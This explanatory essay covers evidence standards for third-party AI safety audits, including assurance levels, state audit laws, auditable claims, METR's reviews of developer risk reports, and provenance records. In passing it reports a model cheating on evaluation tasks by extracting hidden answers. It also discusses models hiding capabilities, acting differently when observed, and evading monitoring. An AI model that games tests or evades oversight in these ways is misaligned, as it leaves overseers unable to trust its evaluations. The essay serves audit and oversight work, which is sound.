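# Evidence acceptance criteria for AI safety audits

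## AI safety audits and what counts as evidence in them

In an AI safety audit, someone outside a company examines what the company says about the safety of its AI system. The auditor gathers evidence about a statement such as "we tested this model for help with biological weapons before releasing it" and reports whether the evidence supports it. Most of the evidence, such as test results, server logs, meeting notes and staff interviews, comes from the company being audited, so much of the auditor's job is deciding which of it to rely on.

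*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Under this definition, a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verifies whether specific claims are true and evaluates the company's systems and practices against a standard. That standard may be a law, the company's own published policy or accepted industry practice.

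A capability test is narrower than an audit. The tester gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and counts how many it solves. The score describes one version of one model under one set of conditions. An auditor also wants to know whether customers now use that version, whether staff ran the test the way the company described, and whether the company left another model with fewer safeguards untested. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole company from one part of it. One of their examples is a company with a well-defended public product but poorly defended storage for its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards.

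An outside review of a company's own risk report comes closer to an audit. The reviewer assesses whether the evidence in the report supports its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels, though they concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls much the same exercise a "holistic review" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which leaves auditing out of scope. A reviewer starts from a document the company chose to write, whereas an auditor with wider access can ask for records that the document leaves out.

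Few organisations do this work. Besides METR, the private evaluators include Apollo Research (deceptive behaviour in models), SecureBio (biological risks) and Irregular (cyberattacks). The British and American governments have their own testers, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nearly all of these organisations started out testing models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of an AI company's internal processes or risk culture. Accountancy firms and product-testing laboratories have long done such work in other industries, and much of AI auditing's vocabulary comes from accounting.

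### Claims, criteria and the two tests of evidence

The *auditee* is the organization whose AI system the auditor examines. A *claim* is a statement about the system or its developer that the auditor checks, and a *criterion* is the standard the auditor checks it against. *Audit evidence* is any record, test result, document or statement the auditor uses to reach a conclusion. Suppose a company claims that it never releases a model until its safety team has signed off, as its policy requires. The policy is the criterion. The evidence might be the sign-off form, the log showing when the model was released, and an interview with the engineer who released it. *Acceptance criteria*, which are separate from the criterion, are the conditions that each piece of evidence must meet before the auditor relies on it.

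Financial auditors judge evidence by its sufficiency and appropriateness. Sufficiency is whether there is enough evidence. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, which depends on its relevance (whether it bears on the claim being audited) and its reliability (whether its source and handling make it trustworthy).

Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks 99 percent of requests for help with weapons. Ten such requests, drawn at random and all blocked, are relevant and may be reliable, but they are too few. A filter that blocks only 90 percent would also stop all ten about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). It takes about 300 requests before a filter that blocks less than 99 percent would be unlikely to stop them all. Ten thousand blocked requests for pirated films would be enough in number but irrelevant to the claim. Ten thousand weapons requests in a spreadsheet that an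 employee typed up the night before the audit would be relevant and numerous but unreliable, and another ten thousand rows from the same employee would not make them more reliable.

The amount of evidence an auditor needs also depends on how strong a conclusion they want to give. Under *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the statement is wrong. *Reasonable assurance* takes more work and supports a positive conclusion that the statement is right in all the ways that matter. Neither is a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues point to an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise less than that.

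### Why AI evidence is hard to judge

An accountant can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but AI auditors seldom have such an independent source, because the auditee wrote most of the records and ran most of the tests. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only the access of an ordinary user, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any deeper assessment. They cite Boeing as a cautionary example. The company itself certified 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people, and in internal surveys 39 percent of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management.

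The audited system also keeps changing. A company can change how it behaves without changing the model, by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter, connecting a new tool or routing some users to a different model. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically once those assumptions fail. A test result without a system version and date is weak evidence, even if the test was run carefully.

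The same question can draw different answers from one run to the next, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. According to the Frontier Model Forum, scores can also shift with small changes in wording or in settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses. A more important cause of some of the variation may be who the model thinks it is talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce changed the identity they presented to a model but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to be more cautious with people it took for AI lab employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a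 model when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was unconvinced by random sampling because it does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right to me, since ordinary traffic is better evidence than deliberate tests of what a model does now, but worse evidence of what it could do.

Much of the material is also sensitive. Model weights and training data are worth stealing, security documents would help an attacker, and privacy law, trade-secret law and export controls limit who may see what. An auditor may have to work from a summary, from a redacted copy, or at a supervised desk in the company's offices. What the auditor may publish afterwards is also disputed. More documents do not always help. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

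### Hashes and signatures

Two tools from cryptography help with reliability. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one letter changes the whole hash. The hash of "hello" is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so if an auditor records the hash of a results file on Monday and gets the same hash on Friday, the file has not changed in between. The match does not show whether the results were honest on Monday.

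A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a secret number, the private key. The signer transforms the file's hash with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can reverse the step and compare the result with the file's hash. In a toy version, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33 and keep the remainder. For a file whose hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which is 16,384, and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker raises 16 to the third power, which is 4,096, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. A substituted file with a hash of 5 would fail the check. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which keeps outsiders from working out the private key. An auditee's signature on a log shows that someone with the auditee's key issued it, but not that the log is true.

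### How far each level relies on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in length, cost and access, but it is most useful to compare them by what the auditor still has to take on trust.

| Level | Taken on trust | Checked directly | Can still slip through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | The behaviour of one system, usually over a few weeks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
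| AAL-2, moderate | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | A sample of the company's own tests, run again; whether the audited model is the deployed one; decision records | Trouble in unsampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models, with full access to their internals; accounts of computing power; major decisions as they happen | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
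| AAL-4, very high | Almost nothing the company says | The hardware itself, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The evidence requirements change most between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit relies on the company's formal statements for much of its evidence. At AAL-2, those statements only make the work more efficient, and the conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditors gathered themselves over several months. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with what accountants call reasonable assurance. It can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to lie could still deceive the auditors. The two upper levels are meant to rule that out, and AAL-4 is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties.

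They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

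### Where the rules stand

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither uses these levels. SB 813 creates an official title, "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for awarding it, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may charge those companies market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result. The statute sets criteria for auditors but none for evidence, and it does not require developers to undergo audits.

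AB 1405 addresses evidence more directly. The agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must keep the documentation behind its results and include it in the report, which must also disclose "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but Krywko found in September 2026 that no standard yet defined a rigorous AI audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting rules by covering the required subjects and following their profession's standards. Those standards already require sufficient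 and appropriate evidence, so California law incorporates both tests by reference, but only for accountants.

Illinois instead started by requiring audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028.

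The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills. In August BSA (2026) said they "put the cart before the horse" by setting up an auditing regime before standards for it existed. In its letter of 25 August to SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, BSA objected that the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods. It warned that California might drift away from international standards, and that companies might feel forced to buy audits that the law calls voluntary, because courts may treat an audit to an "identified" standard as relevant in a lawsuit over harm. BSA preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves.

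The complaint about thin qualifications is fair, since the enacted text leaves nearly all of the detail to the agency. But some of the gaps come from the 24 August amendments, which BSA welcomed and which removed a plan for the state to write its own safety standards. The statute partly addresses the objection about lawsuits. It creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard, but it has no clause on what a court may infer from the absence of an audit. The industry was not united on the legislation. OpenAI, a BSA member, supported both measures, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

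## How auditors fix a claim and weigh the evidence for it

An auditor cannot tell whether evidence is good enough until the claim is exact. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) and claims that "a person approves every external email" the agent sends. The auditor does not know whether a click in a chat window counts as approval, or whether one approval may cover twenty emails. Until someone settles both questions, the auditor could read the same server log as confirming the claim or refuting it.

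Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim *auditable* when someone has specified four things about it. For the email claim they are:

- The policy and its version. Under version 3 of the firm's policy P-7, every email with an attachment that leaves the firm needs a *grant*, which is a permission from a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.
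- The actions and the period. The claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026.
- The records, with their writers. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass, logs the deliveries. The auditor must be able to obtain all three.
- The decision rule, which links what the records show to a verdict.

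"Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition, whatever the logs contain. The two sides also need to agree on terms such as "approval" before they examine the evidence. If they first argue about the meaning after an awkward email has turned up, the firm has a strong incentive to prefer a loose one.

Making a claim exact usually makes it narrower. The rewritten claim leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without approval and still comply with P-7. An auditor who finds that the March claim is true has not confirmed the firm's original claim, so the audit report should give both wordings.

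Zhao adapted the definition from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information. Before accepting such an engagement, the auditor must establish that the parties' roles are suitable, that the subject can be measured consistently, and that the criteria are suitable and available to the report's readers. The auditor must also expect to obtain the necessary evidence and give a written conclusion, and the engagement must have a rational purpose. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. P-7 looks weak on completeness if the concern is leaked information, because it ignores the body of the email.

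Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives a similar example about hiring software. An auditor cannot audit the claim "the system is fair" but can check whether selection rates across demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance. In established fields, the auditor can usually take the criteria from a recognised body. Most AI criteria are still written for a single engagement, so the auditor has to judge the criteria as well as the evidence. An AI developer may also own the system, measure it and hire the auditor, which are roles that ISAE 3000 keeps apart.

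### Three verdicts

Zhao's decision rule has three outcomes for a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an authenticated action broke the policy. It is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

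The two definite verdicts need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the agent sent 2,000 emails with attachments in March and one of them had no grant. Finding that email disproves the claim that they all had grants, even if other evidence is missing. An auditor who checks 300 of the 2,000 at random has a 15 percent chance of picking it. Even if all 2,000 had grants, checking them would not prove the claim if the agent might have sent another email that nobody logged. Zhao proves that records written by the auditee alone can never rule that out.

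When a violation consists of something absent, the evidence contradicts the claim only if the relevant records are complete. For example, a missing grant counts against the firm only if the grant log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved the email. If the log has a gap, the auditor can't tell whether the approval was never given or its record is missing.

A practising auditor would often be less strict. Financial auditors ignore errors too small to affect a reader's decisions, and they draw conclusions from samples. Zhao leaves both practices aside. A firm that wants to allow for occasional mistakes can claim that at least 99 percent of emails had a grant, but it must say so beforehand, and the decision rule must then include a sample size and an acceptable chance of error.

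### The email claim under five states of the evidence

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of the evidence. The records are constructed for teaching, and no real agent produced them.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it holds no record of emails, so the auditor can't yet decide whether the claim about March is true. Companies often offer this kind of evidence, such as a screenshot of a setting or a diagram of the approval process.

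Next, the auditor gets three logs with matching records of one email. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment hash. Four seconds later, the gateway logged the delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash it had computed itself. The agent's log lists the same grant. Based on these three separately written records, this email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

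The third state concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface but no reference to a grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. The March claim is contradicted because P-7 defines approval as a grant from the server. Someone using the account does seem to have clicked to confirm, so the email might have passed on a loose reading of "a person approves every external email", but the agent's interface is not an independent source of evidence about what a person did. Even a grant would not have shown whether the person understood what they were approving.

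In the fourth state, the agent's log records no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so the verdict for that email is undecidable. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This seems right, because a firm could otherwise benefit from losing the log of its worst hour.

Finally, the firm supplies an agent log with valid signatures and an unbroken chain of hashes. The log lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, someone may have removed its entry, or a person may have used the same account. Until another record shows who sent it, the auditor cannot call it a violation by the agent. The signatures cannot resolve the discrepancy because they authenticate only the entries the firm supplied.

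### Which evidence counts for more

The auditor in that example didn't have to rank the logs, because the policy specified which one mattered. Most claims rest on several kinds of evidence, and the auditor has to decide what to believe when they conflict. Accountants have general rules for this in ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Evidence from an independent outside source is usually more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that comes through someone else, and a document is better than a spoken answer. Internal records are more reliable when the company has working controls over them.

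For an AI company, those rules rank evidence roughly in the order below, from most to least reliable. The examples all concern the claim that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided.

| Kind of evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor's own test | The auditor sets the model hacking tasks | The model may hold back, cheat or differ from the deployed version |
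| A third party's record | A government tester's results | The tester may have had an older version or little time |
| The auditee's system record | Automatic logs of the company's test runs | The company controls the logging and chooses which runs to hand over |
| The auditee's documents | A report summarising those runs | The writer selects and interprets, sometimes long afterwards |
| The auditee's assurances | A statement that staff know of no way to make the model do better | It depends on the speaker's knowledge and candour |

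The order concerns only reliability. If the claim is that the company tested the model *before* releasing it, a test the auditor runs today is irrelevant, however careful, and a dated bill from a cloud provider may be better evidence.

The evidence that ranks highest in the table is sometimes the weakest part of the case. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71, with an uncertainty range from 13 hours to 11,400. METR considered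 none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model would not enable fully automated AI research partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which rank lower in the table.

METR relied even more on the developer in September, when it based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days. This can be reasonable when an assessor's own tests are too small or too easy, but the conclusion then depends on how honestly and completely the company answered.

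### Developer assurances

Some facts are known only to the company. An outside tester who sees a model fail a task cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or learned in training to hide it. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". The evaluation took three weeks. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, or to survive and copy itself outside anyone's control.

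In its system card for GPT-5, the safety document it publishes with a model, OpenAI set out three assumptions behind METR's conclusions and gave examples of the assertions supporting them:

- The model's training had not made METR's results misleading. OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that no direct training pressure had pushed the model to obscure bad intentions in its written reasoning.
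- The model's capacity for deception and sabotage was not a large jump over earlier models. OpenAI stated that the measured abilities fitted the trend in computing power used for training.
- OpenAI's researchers had seen nothing at odds with METR's results. OpenAI stated that it knew of no contradicting evidence, and of no internal tools or prompting techniques that would drastically improve performance.

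METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading. This is a fair use of an assurance. A specific written denial is better evidence than silence because someone has to think about the question, and the company can later be shown to have been wrong. Sato, a METR employee, explained that the published report left out some details and exact wording of the checklist, so outsiders could assess less of this than METR could.

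METR used the method again in November 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It sent the checklist on 5 November and five days later received answers to what it called the "most critical portions". METR said that it had not verified the answers and was assuming they were true. For GPT-5, OpenAI had said that it knew of no techniques or tools that drastically improved performance, but this time it said that it had shared any such techniques with METR. Readers cannot tell from the new answer whether any such techniques existed, because it could be true either way.

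Because the tests depend on the assurances, good tests cannot make up for a false assurance. Suppose an auditor is 95 percent confident in a conclusion if the company's assurances are true, and 90 percent confident that they are. The auditor can then be only about 86 percent confident in the conclusion (0.95 × 0.90), plus whatever chance there is that it holds even if the assurances are false. Repeating the tests can raise only the first number. To raise the second, the auditor needs training records, interviews with several people, or access to the company's internal systems. Similarly, financial auditors must obtain signed letters from managers at the end of an audit but may not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own.

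### A conclusion METR accepted on evidence it did not

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

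The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. Sixteen answers of "unlikely", however careful, therefore could not show that the risk was very low.

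Five of the 16 first gave some other answer. Anthropic followed up with those five by direct message and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no", because one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing response.

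The survey's wording also favoured the same answer. Its title named the danger level at issue, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. In its randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster.

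Two more objections concerned the reasoning, so even a perfect survey would not have answered them. The first was that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. The second was that Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for every other dangerous field without arguing for the comparison.

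METR graded several of these faults as "significant" and none as "critical", the grade for a fault serious enough to make it disagree with the conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone, but it had other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. A single pass-or-fail grade would not have distinguished weak evidence for the claim from evidence against it.

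Most of the remedies required little effort. METR suggested adding an answer option for chances below 1 percent (or letting respondents fill in any percentage), surveying more people and using neutral wording. It also published a second version of the review that anticipated corrections by Anthropic. That version dropped the complaint about the miscount and a smaller one about the missing word "modest", but kept the verdict.

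Anthropic later gave METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic reported that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the company's August report and drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

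### When the auditee refuses

If an auditor asks for a record and does not get it, they first look for another way to establish the same fact. If there is none, they choose between narrowing the scope, qualifying the conclusion and giving no conclusion.

Suppose the firm with the email agent will not release its grant log. The auditor can no longer test whether a person approved each email, but can still compare the agent's log with the gateway's and report whether the two match. That claim is narrower, and an honest auditor says so at the top of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) opened their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by explaining that they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that the review was "relatively lightweight". They do not mention being refused any information.

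If the company withholds only one week of the grant log, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion covering March except for that week. Accountants give qualified conclusions when the gap could matter but its effects are confined. When the gap could undermine the whole conclusion, they issue a *disclaimer*, which states that they cannot give a conclusion, or withdraw. If the company sets limits beforehand that would clearly lead to a disclaimer, ISAE 3000 normally requires the auditor to turn the work down. This keeps companies from advertising audits that could not have reached a conclusion.

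AI assessors have no agreed wording for this yet. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR raised the question of whether future models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring instead of becoming better behaved. It said that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle this, because the answer requires deep access to internal systems. This is in effect a disclaimer on one claim, and it is useful because it names the missing access. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assurances, METR instead reached a conclusion on the assumption that the unverified answers were true. A reader who misses that assumption will think the conclusion is stronger than it is.

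If a firm refuses to provide a record, the auditor should be more careful with everything else the firm says, particularly if the record would have been easy to produce. The refusal does not prove a violation, because the firm may have a duty to protect its customers' data or may be disorganised.

Courts handle doubtful evidence differently. In a US federal jury trial, the judge decides what evidence the jury may hear. An employee's written account of an incident may be inadmissible as hearsay unless it meets an exception, such as the one for records a business routinely makes at the time of the events. The judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A confidential memo to the company's lawyer may be excluded even if it is true, because the law protects the lawyer-client relationship.

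Acceptance criteria limit what an auditor may *rely on*, but the auditor may look at anything. Unlike a court, an auditor has no jury to protect, so they can read everything available, including gossip, and give weak evidence little weight. A rumour that staff skipped a safety test is poor support for a finding but a good reason to ask for the test logs. Evidence that a court admits may still fail an auditor's criteria, as when a log is too incomplete to support the auditor's conclusion.

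Courts also have powers that a private auditor usually lacks. A judge can order a company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing. If a party to a federal civil case destroys electronic records to deprive the other side of them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. An auditor under contract can usually only report that evidence is missing or withdraw from the audit.

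### Whether it is too early to audit

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that AI safety is ready for the terms "verifying" and "auditing." In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026), she wrote that using them puts the cart before the horse. The Business Software Alliance had used the same phrase to argue against California's audit bills, but Cotra wants much more outside investigation.

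Her objection concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Nobody can confidently limit the risk even over a few months, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. She wants outside investigators to spend less time on companies' existing claims and more on producing evidence by forming and testing hypotheses, as scientists do. She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that companies can copy what works, outside scientists can join the debate, and everyone can see which evaluators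 do good work.

Auditors can still check narrow claims. They don't need a theory of machine intentions to check whether a person approved each email in March. Brown points to the audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, for which the European Commission took ISAE 3000 as its benchmark. Brown works for BABL AI, an audit firm that lobbied for that approach, but his account of the results is unflattering to auditors. He says they could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform followed its own policies, but largely lacked criteria for assessing the algorithms' behaviour, so each firm had to construct its own.

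Checking narrow claims works for what a company did and recorded, but much less well for how dangerous its model is. Anthropic's staff survey contained both kinds of claim. METR could check how many people had answered "unlikely", and it caught a miscount, but even a correct count doesn't measure catastrophic risk. A company could also have an auditor confirm many true, narrow claims and leave out the most important one.

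More access does not remove the difficulty either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had far more internal evidence than in the spring. Yet much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

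Cotra is right, then, about the largest claims. She also accepts that verification is valuable, and her own proposal depends on it. As she acknowledges, outside scientists who read a published investigation will have to trust that the evaluator is not lying. The evaluator in turn has to know that the company's logs are genuine and that nobody removed the inconvenient ones.

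## How provenance records tie evidence to a system

A genuine and complete log is no use to an auditor if it describes the wrong system. *Provenance* is the documented origin and history of a record, dataset or model. Auditors use it to identify exactly which system a piece of evidence describes and who handled that evidence before they received it. Lawyers call the record of who handled evidence the *chain of custody*.

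In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. But Meta had submitted an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its own policies. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked around 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but both versions were called Maverick, and many readers took the score to be about the model they could use.

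### What the record has to identify

A model's name does not identify a system, since the company can change the prompt, filters and tools around the model. The record should cover at least these parts:

| Part | What to record | How a change can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A hash of every file | A compressed or retrained copy can keep the old name |
| Configuration | Sampling settings, reasoning effort, number format | The same weights reason for less time and make more mistakes |
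| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions | One added sentence can change what the model refuses |
| Tools | Each tool's definition and permissions | An agent tested offline may have internet access in use |
| Surrounding software | The version of the program that runs the agent | A new version may retry failed steps or keep a longer memory |
| Safeguards | Filters, their thresholds and any approval steps | The test may have run behind a stricter filter |
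| Grader | The program or model that scores the answers | The same answers get a different score |

The grader is not part of the deployed system, but the test result depends on it.

Changing a system's settings can affect its behaviour more than altering its weights. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding assistants built on Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights are public. They changed settings that a provider may legitimately change, such as switching off the model's reasoning. On a standardised scale, three of these changes moved the assistant's behaviour a median distance of 4.6 to 13.5 from the default, compared with 1.7 to 3.1 for three altered copies of the weights.

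The right model can therefore still give very inaccurate results. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three "shadow APIs", which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 percent through each of the resellers. Its answers through the resellers to a separate set of questions, used to identify the model, still matched the real model's. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the resellers provided the model they named, but its official test score didn't apply to their services.

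### Making and checking a record

A company can make a provenance record in four steps:

1. *Hash each part.* The weights of a large model fill many files, so the company lists every file name with its hash. Prompts, tool definitions and filter settings are files too, and go on the same list.
2. *Sign the list.* One signature then covers everything on it. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool in April 2025 that does this for models.
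3. *Link inputs to outputs.* The results of a safety test form another file with its own hash. The record links that hash to the hashes of the system, the test questions and the grader, and names whoever ran the test.
4. *Log each transfer.* When the test team sends the results to the legal department, and the legal department sends them to the auditor, each side logs the time, the other party and the file's hash.

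The auditor works backwards from the results file, first hashing it themselves and comparing the hash with the one in the last transfer entry. They check the signature with a public key obtained separately, because a forger could supply a false key along with a false file. Then they follow the links from the result to the system, and compare the recorded list of file hashes for that system with one taken from the servers that customers use. This last comparison is the easiest to fake, because an auditor who receives only a spreadsheet of hashes and never sees the deployed files is relying on the company's word for which files its servers loaded.

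Several public formats exist for such records. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. The weights and the questions are entities, the test run is an activity that used them, the results file is an entity that the run generated, and the engineer is an agent. PROV does not protect records against tampering. The in-toto framework uses signed statements called *attestations*, each of which describes a file and identifies it by hash. A project's owner can also publish a plan of the required steps and who may carry out each one, and software can reject a product if a step is missing or was signed by the wrong person.

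SLSA ("supply-chain levels for software artifacts") grades how hard the record of a software build would be to forge. At its first build level, a record exists. At the second, the service that ran the build signs it. At the third, that service is hardened so that the people whose software it builds cannot access the signing key. Likewise, a safety test result signed by a testing platform that the model's developers can't control is better evidence than one they signed themselves. However, SLSA was designed for software files, so it can show how a file was built but not which file a server is running today.

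*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library, released in July 2026, for tracing a single conclusion back to its evidence. The library records six types of event: a source document or dataset, a retrieval, a transformation of data, an inference (a model producing an output), a decision, and an attestation, in which a person signs off on an earlier event. Each event records who or what was responsible and links to the earlier events it depended on. A reviewer can start from a statement such as "third-quarter revenue was $4.2 million" and trace it back through the calculation to the original spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet is confidential, the event can store a hash of the spreadsheet instead of its contents.

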